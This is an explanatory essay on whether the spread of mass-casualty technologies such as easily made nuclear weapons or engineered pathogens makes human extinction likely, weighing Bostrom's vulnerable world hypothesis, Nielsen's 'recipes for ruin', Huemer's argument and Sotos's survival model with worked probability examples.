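# Does the Spread of Dangerous Technology Make Human Extinction the Likely Outcome?

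## What the question asks, and the ways to read it

A few technologies allow a small number of people to kill a very large number. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and engineered diseases may become another. So far only governments have owned nuclear weapons, but knowledge spreads and equipment gets cheaper. People who study global catastrophes have long argued about what would happen if thousands or millions of people gained such power. Some conclude that somebody would eventually use it and humanity would then probably die out. Others agree that somebody would use it but expect survivors, perhaps living in the ruins of modern civilization. Still others think governments and defences would adapt in time to prevent a catastrophe.

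Part of this disagreement is real, and part of it arises because "extinction is likely" can mean several things. An argument that supports one meaning may not support the others.

A dangerous technology is one that lets its user kill on a vast scale. It has proliferated, or spread, once many independent states, groups or individuals can obtain and use it. By that standard, nuclear weapons have hardly spread. In *World nuclear forces*, published in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states, with an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make.

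In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed anyone to build a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. He reasons that, with so many people able to do it, hundreds would each destroy a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. He sketches two endings, and people are still alive in both. In the better one, states ban the materials and watch everybody. In the worse one, order breaks down into nuclear civil wars, which may stop only when society is too ruined for anyone to build a bomb.

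The danger from an easily obtained weapon depends on how much damage a single use can do. Bostrom compares a small nuclear device with a biological weapon that can kill billions in one release. Either takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities might well escape in a world with the nuclear device, but he thinks civilization would probably last a few years in a world with the biological weapon.

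### The possible outcomes

Extinction means that no human beings are left. Some surveys use a stand-in, such as fewer than 5,000 people alive.

Collapse here means the worldwide failure of government and of industrial food, water and power for months or longer. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom points out that every recorded collapse of a society was local, and other societies carried on. Survivors of a global collapse might or might not rebuild, but Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but never recover from. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong and colleagues allow for more bad outcomes. In some of their scenarios, the survivors live without industry, or even without farming, for many generations and then die out in a later disaster. Because this extinction comes long after the collapse, anyone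 counting outcomes has to decide whether to attribute it to the original weapon.

Lasting instability means repeated disasters and disorder over decades or centuries, but humanity survives. Stabilization is a change in defences, policing or government that stops a dangerous technology from causing catastrophe. It can come before any disaster or after several. Permanent oppression is what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia in *The Precipice* (2020), where civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Stabilization and permanent oppression can overlap, because surveillance good enough to catch everyone building a bomb at home would also be useful to a tyrant. Cremer and Kemp raise this objection to Bostrom's proposals in *Democratising Risk* (2021).

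Many writers group some of these outcomes under the term existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery or permanent oppression. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains that the wider term exists because analysts worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad without killing everyone. But "potential" is hard to measure. Cremer and Kemp observe that under Bostrom's original definition, a world where people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, in the same class as near-term extinction by nuclear war. Because the term covers more than extinction, an estimate for existential catastrophe is not an estimate for extinction. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists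 have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six figure for existential catastrophe as if it were for extinction.

Authors also disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) set thresholds at the loss of 10 and 25 per cent of the world's population, and concede that both are partly arbitrary. The 10 per cent threshold is meant to mark a loss with a precedent, and the 25 per cent threshold an unprecedented one. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a forecasting project with separate questions on extinction and on the death of 10 per cent of the population.

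| Source | Term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours (Karger) | Catastrophic risk | At least 10% of people dead within five years |
| Kemp and colleagues | Global decimation risk | At least 10% dead, plus severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades |
| Bostrom | Civilizational devastation | Anything at least as bad as 15% dead, or world output down by more than half for over a decade |
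| Kemp and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | 25% dead, plus the same disruption |

The world has a little over eight billion people, so reaching the 10 per cent threshold would mean more than 800 million deaths, but could leave more than seven billion people alive. An economic slump could in principle meet Bostrom's test with far fewer deaths. So someone could prove that the spread of a technology leads to devastation and still have shown very little about whether it leads to extinction.

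### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "the spread of dangerous technology makes extinction likely" can be read in three ways. It may mean only that extinction is more probable with the spread than without it (the increase claim). It may mean that extinction is the most likely single outcome, ahead of collapse, stabilization and each of the others (the plurality claim). Or it may mean that extinction is more likely than all the other outcomes together, which puts its probability above 50 per cent (the majority claim).

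The increase claim is true if the spread of dangerous technology raises the chance of human extinction at all, even by one in a million. It could still be false, because the science behind a weapon can also produce defences, as biotechnology produces vaccines.

Whether the plurality claim is true depends on how one divides up the alternatives. If extinction has a probability of 25 per cent and five other outcomes have 15 per cent each, extinction is the most probable outcome, although the odds are three to one against it. But if two of those five, "collapse with recovery" and "collapse without recovery", are counted as a single outcome, that outcome has a probability of 30 per cent and extinction is no longer the most probable, even though nothing in the world has changed. The majority claim does not have this problem, and it is probably what most people understand by "the likely outcome".

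If the majority claim is true, so is the plurality claim. But both could be true without the spread of technology being the cause, because extinction might already have been probable for some other reason.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the claims can be. Suppose the spread of some technology raises the chance of a global catastrophe within a century from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. Suppose also that the conditional probability of extinction, meaning the chance that everyone dies given that a global catastrophe has occurred, is 2 per cent.

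Before the spread, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent of 2 per cent, or 0.2 per cent. Afterwards it is 50 per cent of 2 per cent, or 1 per cent. Extinction has become five times as likely, which should alarm anyone who cares about the survival of the species. But the chance of a catastrophe with survivors is 49 per cent, 49 times the chance of extinction, and the chance of a century with no global catastrophe is 50 per cent. In this example, the increase claim is clearly true and the other two are clearly false.

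The example holds the 2 per cent fixed, but a technology in many hands might also make each catastrophe deadlier. If the figure rises to 10 per cent after the spread, the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, 25 times what it was at the start, and catastrophe with survivors is still nine times likelier than extinction. With a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, no figure can make the majority claim true, because even if every catastrophe killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be exactly 50 per cent. A product of probabilities can exceed one half only if each of them does. Someone who holds the majority claim must therefore believe both that a global catastrophe is more likely than not and that such a catastrophe would more likely than not kill everyone.

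All of this assumes a time limit of a century, and a different limit can change the answer. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A 50 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century corresponds to a steady hazard of about 0.7 per cent a year. The 1 per cent chance of extinction corresponds to about 0.01 per cent a year. If that hazard never fell, extinction would become more likely than not after about 6,900 years, so the majority claim would be true over the next seven millennia even though it is false for this century. The hazard may not stay constant for that long, since stabilization would bring it down. Estimates in the literature often differ in their time limits as well as in what they count. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom reports the philosopher John Leslie's figure of 30 per cent for humanity failing to survive the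 next five centuries. On the same page he recalls his own earlier view that anything under 25 per cent would be misguided, but that figure was for existential disaster with no time limit, so the two can't be compared directly.

Base rates raise a similar problem. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a comparable set of past cases, and the difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable. An estimated 99.9 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct. This is excellent evidence that humanity will not last for ever, but none of those species built weapons, so the figure is almost no help in judging whether weapons will cause our extinction by 2126.

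### How a disaster would have to reach everyone

The example treated "global catastrophe" as a single step. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide the path to extinction into three stages: a disaster starts, grows to global scale, and reaches everyone. Each stage has its own defence. Prevention keeps the disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover after a global catastrophe.

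They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

p = c · g · e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that it then becomes global, given that it has started, and e is the probability that it then causes extinction, given that it has become global. The 50 per cent in the example is c times g, and the 2 per cent is e. Halving any one of the three halves p. For the majority claim all three must be above one half, and if they happen to be equal, each must be above 79 per cent.

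Most discussion of the spread of technology concerns c. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors sort disasters by how many people it takes to start them and what those people knew. When a few people are enough, the cause may be malice, an accident that somebody had foreseen as possible, or a harm that nobody foresaw. More owners plausibly means more of all three. The relevant evidence for this stage is how many people have access, how many of them would want to do harm, how often careful laboratories and armies make mistakes, and how often the police break up a plot in time.

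Evidence about g, by contrast, concerns how damage grows and how fast anyone can react. Some disasters, like a large asteroid strike, are global from the start. Others grow through leverage, where a small trigger sets off a system built to concentrate power, as when a few people in a chain of command can start a nuclear war. Epidemics cascade through many moderate steps, which gives people more chances to intervene. Because epidemics grow exponentially, an early response may do far more than a late one. The relevant evidence includes outbreak records, models of transmission, and studies of how quickly authorities notice trouble and whether they then cooperate.

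For e, the number of people who own the weapon may hardly matter. To kill everyone directly, a disaster must be everywhere at once, travel with people wherever they go, or have someone behind it who hunts down the survivors. In an epidemic, killing everyone means killing even people in shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples. A disaster could also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining the environment people live in or destroying some capability they need in the long run. The relevant evidence is geography, food stocks, climate models and the biology of small populations. An earlier study by Tonn and MacGregor traced a chain of successive catastrophes and concluded that extinction is difficult to reach without one decisive event. Baum and colleagues find the study persuasive, though they add that unprecedented disasters are hard to assess.

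The same weapon can lead to extinction by different routes through the stages. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm and kills everyone through a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail. In another of their scenarios, a conventional war turns nuclear, and the survivors never recover and eventually die out from something an advanced society could easily have avoided. Showing that people could survive the nuclear winter would count against the first route but not the second.

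The formula is the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, so any mistakes come from the numbers people put in. One mistake is to take c and g from an author who uses one threshold for "global catastrophe" and e from an author who uses another. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity, and 2 per cent of those catastrophes kill everyone. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 25 per cent of humanity, and 5 per cent of those kill everyone. Either pair gives the correct chance of extinction, 1 per cent, but multiplying the 50 per cent from the first pair by the 5 per cent from the second gives 2.5 per cent.

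Averages can mislead by much more than this. Suppose that 9 points of the original 10 per cent chance of catastrophe come from wars and accidents that always leave survivors. The other point comes from omnicidal actors, meaning people who want to kill everyone and would act on it, and who succeed in a fifth of the catastrophes they cause. The average e is 2 per cent, as before. If the chance of catastrophe then rises to 50 per cent and all the new catastrophes are wars and accidents, the chance of extinction stays at 0.2 per cent and even the increase claim fails. If omnicidal actors cause all the new catastrophes, it rises to 8.2 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is the same in both cases, so the chance of extinction depends heavily on who the new owners of the technology are and what they want.

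The three authors also acknowledge, but do not solve, the problem that the defences affect one another. Travel restrictions may slow an epidemic but also slow the research that would have made the disease survivable. A global catastrophe can also weaken the defences against the next one, so two in quick succession might cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone. Their example of such a compound disaster, on a much smaller scale, is the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport had diverted planes to another, where congestion forced aircraft to taxi on the runway, and two planes collided.

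## The vulnerable world argument and the step from devastation to extinction

Even a global disaster has to reach everyone before it causes extinction. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the best-known argument about a world where many people can kill on a vast scale, is almost entirely about how a disaster starts and grows. Bostrom says this openly, but some readers treat the hypothesis as an argument about human extinction.

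This fear predates the vulnerable world argument. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that new technologies act over ever larger areas, so one country's misuse of them endangers all the others. Von Neumann doubted that anyone could suppress the dangerous technologies and keep the rest, because the underlying sciences are too closely connected. He thought military secrecy lasted perhaps five years.

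### The premises

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. He concludes that if the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

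People might keep inventing for ever without drawing a black ball from the urn. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) points out that the number of possible designs grows so fast as technology advances that people will never invent almost all of them. This is little comfort if the black ball is a simple device, though, and simple devices are the most dangerous when many people can have them.

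The formal hypothesis drops the urn. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point have a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his description of the present world order, and it has three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
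- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many actors want money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom's argument about a widely available weapon depends mainly on the "apocalyptic residual", the small fraction of people who, he reasons, would choose any given act, however reckless or self-defeating. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers a future weapon would need in order to devastate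 civilization. Halving the number of willing attackers covers less than a third of one order of magnitude, so it would prevent devastation in only a few of the possible cases.

Members of this residual need not want to kill everyone. Someone who blows up a city for money or revenge may not want humanity to go extinct. The residual is therefore much larger than the set of actors who do want extinction, and its existence does not show that there are any such actors.

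Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent dead is also far below extinction, though it is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza, measured as shares of the population. He chose it because he is asking what could justify drastic increases in policing and world governance, and he thinks a disaster far short of extinction could. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, he adds, civilization isn't doomed, since it might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time.

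Bostrom labels a separate version of the vulnerable world hypothesis x-VWH. It holds that at some level of technology an existential catastrophe occurs by default. He sets this version aside and does not defend it. x-VWH also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction.

Informal summaries tend to omit these distinctions. Bostrom gives an intuitive version just before his formal definition, and in it civilization is "destroyed" rather than devastated. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, loosely describes the hypothesis as the idea that intelligent species may almost inevitably discover technologies with which they wipe themselves out. A reader who accepts the formal hypothesis but remembers the loose version ends up with a belief about extinction without an argument for it.

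### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who would cause the devastation and why.

| Type and example | Who causes the devastation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups in the apocalyptic residual | The weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that somebody will use it |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors, usually states | They have strong incentives to use their power destructively |
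| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many ordinary people | Each gains from an act that does slight harm, and the harms add up |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | Normally responsible people | The technology carries a hidden risk that they misjudge |

Only the easy-nukes type is essentially about spread. For "safe first strike", Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could easily track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch. Whoever struck first would come through relatively unharmed, so in a crisis each side would be afraid to wait, even if only two countries had the weapons. For "worse global warming", he imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, with a rise of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. In that case everyone has the dangerous technology, but nobody is using it as a weapon.

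In the strangelet scenario, a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into "strange" matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but Bostrom worries that such a calculation could contain a mistake. In 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. During the Second World War, earlier bomb designers had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it could not.

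Bostrom works through only two scenarios in which everyone certainly dies: a nuclear explosion ignites the atmosphere, or a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter. A single laboratory could cause either one, so neither depends on dangerous technology spreading. He also describes how its spread could lead to devastation, but he does not work out how it could lead to extinction.

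### What easy nukes would need in order to kill everyone

The easy-nukes story begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines Szilard also realizing that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery can be arranged to make a nuclear bomb. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret.

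If he convinced President Roosevelt and the government closed every university physics department, the dismissed physicists would try to work out why. Some would guess correctly, and some of those would be tempted to tell their friends to impress them. Physicists abroad would discover the secret independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, the government might try to remove the materials instead, but metal is too common to eliminate, and broken glass would remain available for years.

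This half of the story is convincing because people let the secret out through ordinary vanity, carelessness and disagreement. The aftermath is harder to judge. In the worse of Bostrom's two endings, the nuclear civil wars bring famine and disease, but they also ruin the society that makes the bombs, which limits the fighting. That limit may come late, because bombs built earlier could outlast the factories. It may also be temporary, because survivors would remember or rediscover the secret, and the danger would return once they could make sheet glass and electricity again.

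That is a cycle of ruin and recovery, and to get from there to extinction something has to be added.

Repeated devastation might eventually lead to extinction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each round has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. Extinction then becomes more likely than not after 35 rounds. If each recovery takes 300 years, that is more than ten thousand years, during which every new civilization would have to rebuild in the same vulnerable way and learn nothing from earlier collapses.

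Escalation would be a quicker route from devastation to extinction. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, grants that easy-to-make nuclear weapons are not directly an existential risk on their own. But he doubts that a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors could avoid nuclear use, and a small attack could set off a major exchange between states. The immediate deaths, nuclear winter and collapse of infrastructure would then at least plausibly threaten extinction, although he notes that people dispute whether such a war could destroy humanity. In this version, the spread of homemade bombs makes a major war more likely, but the war's deadliness depends on the large arsenals that a few states already own.

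Another possibility is a biological weapon. Unlike a bomb, it can start an epidemic that keeps spreading after the laboratory that made the weapon has closed, so the collapse of industry would not stop it. But in Bostrom's biological example, "billions" die, which need not mean everyone.

Bostrom comes closest to putting a number on the step from devastation to extinction in a passage about human motives. He says that if a new technology lets an average individual easily kill at least a million people, it may be roughly equally likely that this person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or every human alive. Taken literally, this gives a one in five chance that the person could kill everyone, and extinction would then follow quickly unless states could stop every attempt.

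In the other four cases the deaths would add up across attacks, but not in proportion to the number of attackers. In simple arithmetic, 8,000 attackers who each kill a million people kill everybody, but with bombs, hardly any cities of a million would be left to hit after several hundred attacks. One in five is alarming, though far below the majority claim, and it is probably too high. Bostrom was illustrating how little anyone knows about the size of the threat, not estimating the chance of extinction. The step from a billion deaths to everyone also differs from the earlier steps, because the last people alive would be the hardest to reach.

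The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, takes the step from devastation to extinction that Bostrom leaves out. He argues that technologies keep getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can use almost any of them to do harm. If this continues, a single person will one day be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. Somebody among the eight billion people alive will want to, so humanity would be gone the next day. Huemer presents this as a serious argument against libertarianism and asks his readers for a better answer than monitoring everybody all the time. According to the forum thread *Mike Huemer on the case for tyranny*, he called Bostrom's hypothesis the strongest argument for a strong state when an interviewer asked him about it in 2021.

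Huemer's conclusion would be hard to resist if billions of people could each kill everyone, but the extrapolation to that point is the weak part of his argument. One of his readers suggested that destructive power may not have grown relative to the population, since a prehistoric man could kill a few members of his tribe and a terrorist today kills hundreds or thousands out of billions. The reader added that humanity might occupy many planets by the time one person could destroy a world. Huemer answered that world-destroying technology looks much closer than settlements on other planets. That is a good reply to the second objection, but it doesn't address the first.

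A smooth trend is also a problem for the claim that extinction is likely. If destructive power grows gradually, one person will be able to kill a million people long before one person can kill everyone, and some people will do it. Those disasters might frighten governments into strict controls, as Bostrom expects after the loss of a few great cities, or they might wreck the industries needed to build a weapon that could kill everyone. Extinction would then require a jump in destructive power too sudden for either effect to prevent it, and a steady trend is no evidence for such a jump.

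### Recipes for ruin

Sudden jumps in destructive power do happen. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, called the atomic bomb project foolish and said, as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen retells this story because the mistake was natural. Nothing about ordinary explosives suggests that bringing two inert lumps of material together could destroy a city, and only someone who knows a good deal of modern physics would find it believable.

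He worries that nature holds other possibilities of this kind. He uses "recipe for ruin" to mean something that is simple, easy to carry out and nearly impossible to govern, and that could end humanity or at least do catastrophic, world-changing damage.

As an example, Nielsen sketches a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin coat of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one, but magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and use the oxygen. Anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sand alight, and the fire would spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this idea absurd until they had learned a lot of chemistry, and after that any of them could do it. Nielsen has made a few basic checks of the chemistry but no detailed calculations.

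Unlike the glass-and-battery bomb, a single spark on the magnesium planet could reach everyone, because the fuel already lies everywhere and the fire would keep burning even if industry collapsed. If Earth had an equivalent and knowledge of how to trigger it spread, extinction would be the likely outcome. The example shows that such a world is conceivable, but it does not show that we live in one.

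One reason to doubt it is that such things have had billions of years to arise naturally. The usual example is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. If ice-nine could form easily, it would have done so by now, and humans would not exist. Nielsen thinks this argument is reasonable but limited. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction have occurred by chance, and a person who understood water could deliberately look for the dangerous ones. Earth's long survival is therefore better evidence that such a thing is unlikely to arise by accident than that nobody could design it.

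Nielsen at first thought that the existence of such recipes depended only on physics and the technology of the day, but he later decided that it also depends on accidents of history. Whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can respond to it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. The difficulty of making nuclear weapons also looks like an accident. Nielsen estimates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity, so energy can't explain why the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The obstacle is getting the plutonium or enriched uranium, and no law of nature guarantees that the next weapon will have a similar obstacle.

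Predicting whether a recipe will exist therefore requires knowledge of undiscovered science and of the bodies, environment and defences that the weapon would meet. Experiments can't settle the question either. If a cheap invention killed everybody, it would prove that recipes exist, but nobody would be left to learn this, and it would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

Nielsen proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis as a rival to Bostrom's view. It holds that even if humanity stays in the semi-anarchic condition, it is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make it near-inevitable that civilization "will be extinguished". Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, and that many technology enthusiasts treat it as too obvious to need an argument.

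Nielsen deliberately did not make his friendly world hypothesis the exact opposite of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, and both could be true. If some future technology makes it almost certain that a fifth of humanity will die, but no technology ever makes the end of civilization almost certain, then the world is vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's. The spread of technology would be a calamity in that world, but extinction might still be improbable.

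More recently Nielsen has replaced the true-or-false question with "how vulnerable is the world?" In 1900, he writes, the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He writes that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly puts "world-changing destruction", a weaker claim than extinction, within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. He thinks artificial superintelligence would very likely find recipes for ruin, because it would search so much faster than people do. He admits that this is an intuition, and that such intuitions depend heavily on a person's professional background.

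### Missing trends and missing defences

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), replied to Bostrom's paper a year before its journal version appeared. Hanson accepted that the paper does not claim our world is vulnerable. He questioned the common belief that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He had not yet seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of them.

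He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

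This is a serious problem for Huemer, whose argument is an extrapolation. It matters less for Bostrom, because a black ball would break with past experience. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a graph of weapons up to 1944. The comparison per dollar also assumes that attackers pay for their weapons, but one of Hanson's readers pointed out that they could steal them.

Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases. People can cite some unlikely disasters to argue for more government and others to argue for less, and it is very hard to weigh the two sets against each other. Bostrom grants that universal surveillance or a world government could itself go badly wrong.

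The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the randomness of the urn. A good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part, because he has a mental map of how the parts connect and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković wants researchers to draw a similar map of possible technologies, so that they can find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He concedes that critics may think the task too complex, and answers that history is full of feats once thought impossible. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that this task is possible. A map would also help anyone looking for a weapon. According to Nielsen, a leading bomb designer said in an interview that a very simple design existed, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs.

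Another objection is fair to Bostrom's urn metaphor but largely doesn't apply to his hypothesis. It is that the metaphor ignores defences, because if each ball has a fixed colour, a weapon is equally dangerous whatever else people have invented. Bostrom says that a vulnerability ends when people can stop the weapon from doing unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost, and he suggests imagining elastic bands between the balls, so that one invention drags others out with it. His formal definition also refers to a whole set of capabilities, which includes any defences that exist at the time.

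In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok uses the point about defences to argue for faster progress. He expects almost every dangerous technology to have an antidote in the urn, because useful inventions vastly outnumber catastrophic ones. If so, drawing many balls at once makes it more likely that the antidote comes out no later than the weapon. If the urn held only one weapon and its antidote, drawing both together would remove the danger.

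The advantage is much smaller in a fuller urn. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls in random order, including one weapon and its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes before the weapon half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes before or with the weapon about 55 per cent of the time. With ten such pairs in the urn, the chance that all ten antidotes arrive in time is below 1 per cent either way.

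Tabarrok's case is stronger if humanity can survive for a while without the antidote, because faster research would then shorten the wait. But an antidote protects people only once it is deployed. Nielsen observes that defences often need a coordinated response from the whole of society, which can happen only as fast as institutions act, so faster science may produce new weapons sooner without speeding up the response. Some weapons may also have no antidote. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons, in which case an easy way of making them would leave the world permanently vulnerable unless people lost the ability to build them.

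Others expect defences to keep up with new dangers as they have before, when governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol and to nuclear weapons with the non-proliferation treaty. Nielsen considers this the best sceptical reply, but he argues that this approach works only if the dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Huemer is more pessimistic and calls defence "generally a losing game". He recalls that the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles, since a missile cost less than stopping one. That calculation applies to protecting cities. An attacker can devastate a country without hitting the places that are well defended or far away. But killing everyone requires succeeding in those places too, while the defenders need to save only one group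 large enough for humanity to continue. Keeping a few thousand people alive somewhere is probably much cheaper than shielding every city, unless the weapon can reach them on its own.

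## How risk grows with the number of people able to cause disaster

Huemer's argument requires only one person among eight billion to be willing to cause disaster, but disaster could also happen by accident. In an example from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), 500 people each have a "doomsday button" and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that all 500 avoid the mistake is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so their world has about a 99 per cent chance of ending within ten years.

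John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, used the same arithmetic to model engineered disease in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). He calculated a median survival time for human civilization of decades to centuries. His *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the model again to argue that people with biotechnology are a nearer danger than superintelligent machines. In one of that paper's cases, civilization has less than four years. The mathematics is sound, so any mistake must lie in his inputs or in what the model leaves out.

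### The formula

Let E be the number of people who could end civilization, and let P be the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. One person gets through a year without doing it with probability 1 − P. If they all act independently, the chance that civilization is still there after y years is

S = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the value of y at which S has fallen to one half. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

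y = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P))

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P. (The error is about 5 per cent when P is 0.1, and it shrinks quickly below that.) Since ln 0.5 is about −0.7, the minus signs cancel:

median survival time ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

Only the product of E and P matters. Ten times as many people, each a tenth as dangerous, give the same answer.

Sotos usually sets P at one in a million per year. The median survival time is 0.693 / (E × P), where E is the number of capable people, so it is 231 years with 3,000 people, 23 years with 30,000 and about 3.8 years with 180,000. With 7,000 people, the hazard is a steady 0.7 per cent a year, enough for even odds of catastrophe within a century.

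Each additional person able to end civilization adds the same one in a million to the yearly risk, but shortens civilization's median lifespan by less than the person before. The 3,001st person shortens it by 28 days and the 30,001st by less than seven hours, because the median is already much shorter by then. This is why Sotos thinks a superintelligent machine would make little difference in a world where thousands of people could already end civilization.

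A civilization's chance of survival halves with every median lifespan that passes. After 80 median lifespans, only one civilization in 10^24 is left, and Sotos offers this as a reason why we see no others. If 180,000 people are able to cause disaster, 80 median lifespans is about 300 years.

Sotos counts civilization as ended if humanity goes extinct or if people lose so much technology that they can no longer communicate between the stars. Even if all his numbers are right, 3.8 years is the median life of a technical civilization, and the species could last much longer. If one in fifty of these endings killed everyone, and the rest left survivors who could never build such a weapon again, the chance of extinction from this cause would be at most 2 per cent, however large E became.

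### Who the 180,000 people are

Sotos got his figure by counting the people who published at least five scientific articles with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. He supposes that anyone with sophisticated knowledge of these techniques could create, or at least copy, a plague that ends civilization. He calls the count a proxy and admits that this part of his paper is speculative.

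The number of people who publish genetics papers is a poor proxy for E, the number of people able to cause disaster. Some contribute only the statistics or the patients' samples, and many others work on crops or inherited diseases. Even experts on viruses have shown only that they can do research on them. Nobody has ever made a weapon that could end civilization, and making one would require skills that publication records don't measure. The count also misses people who work in secret and never publish, but there would have to be a great many of them to offset all the people wrongly included. So E is probably much too large, and the estimate of 3.8 years much too short.

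As evidence that the ability exists, Sotos notes that nobody in the dispute over whether scientists created the Covid-19 virus claimed that people in 2019 were incapable of engineering such a virus. This is fair evidence about the ability to cause a pandemic, but not about the ability to cause extinction. By his count, Covid had killed 4 million people in 18 months, about 0.05 per cent of humanity, and he says himself that it was not an "end-times" plague.

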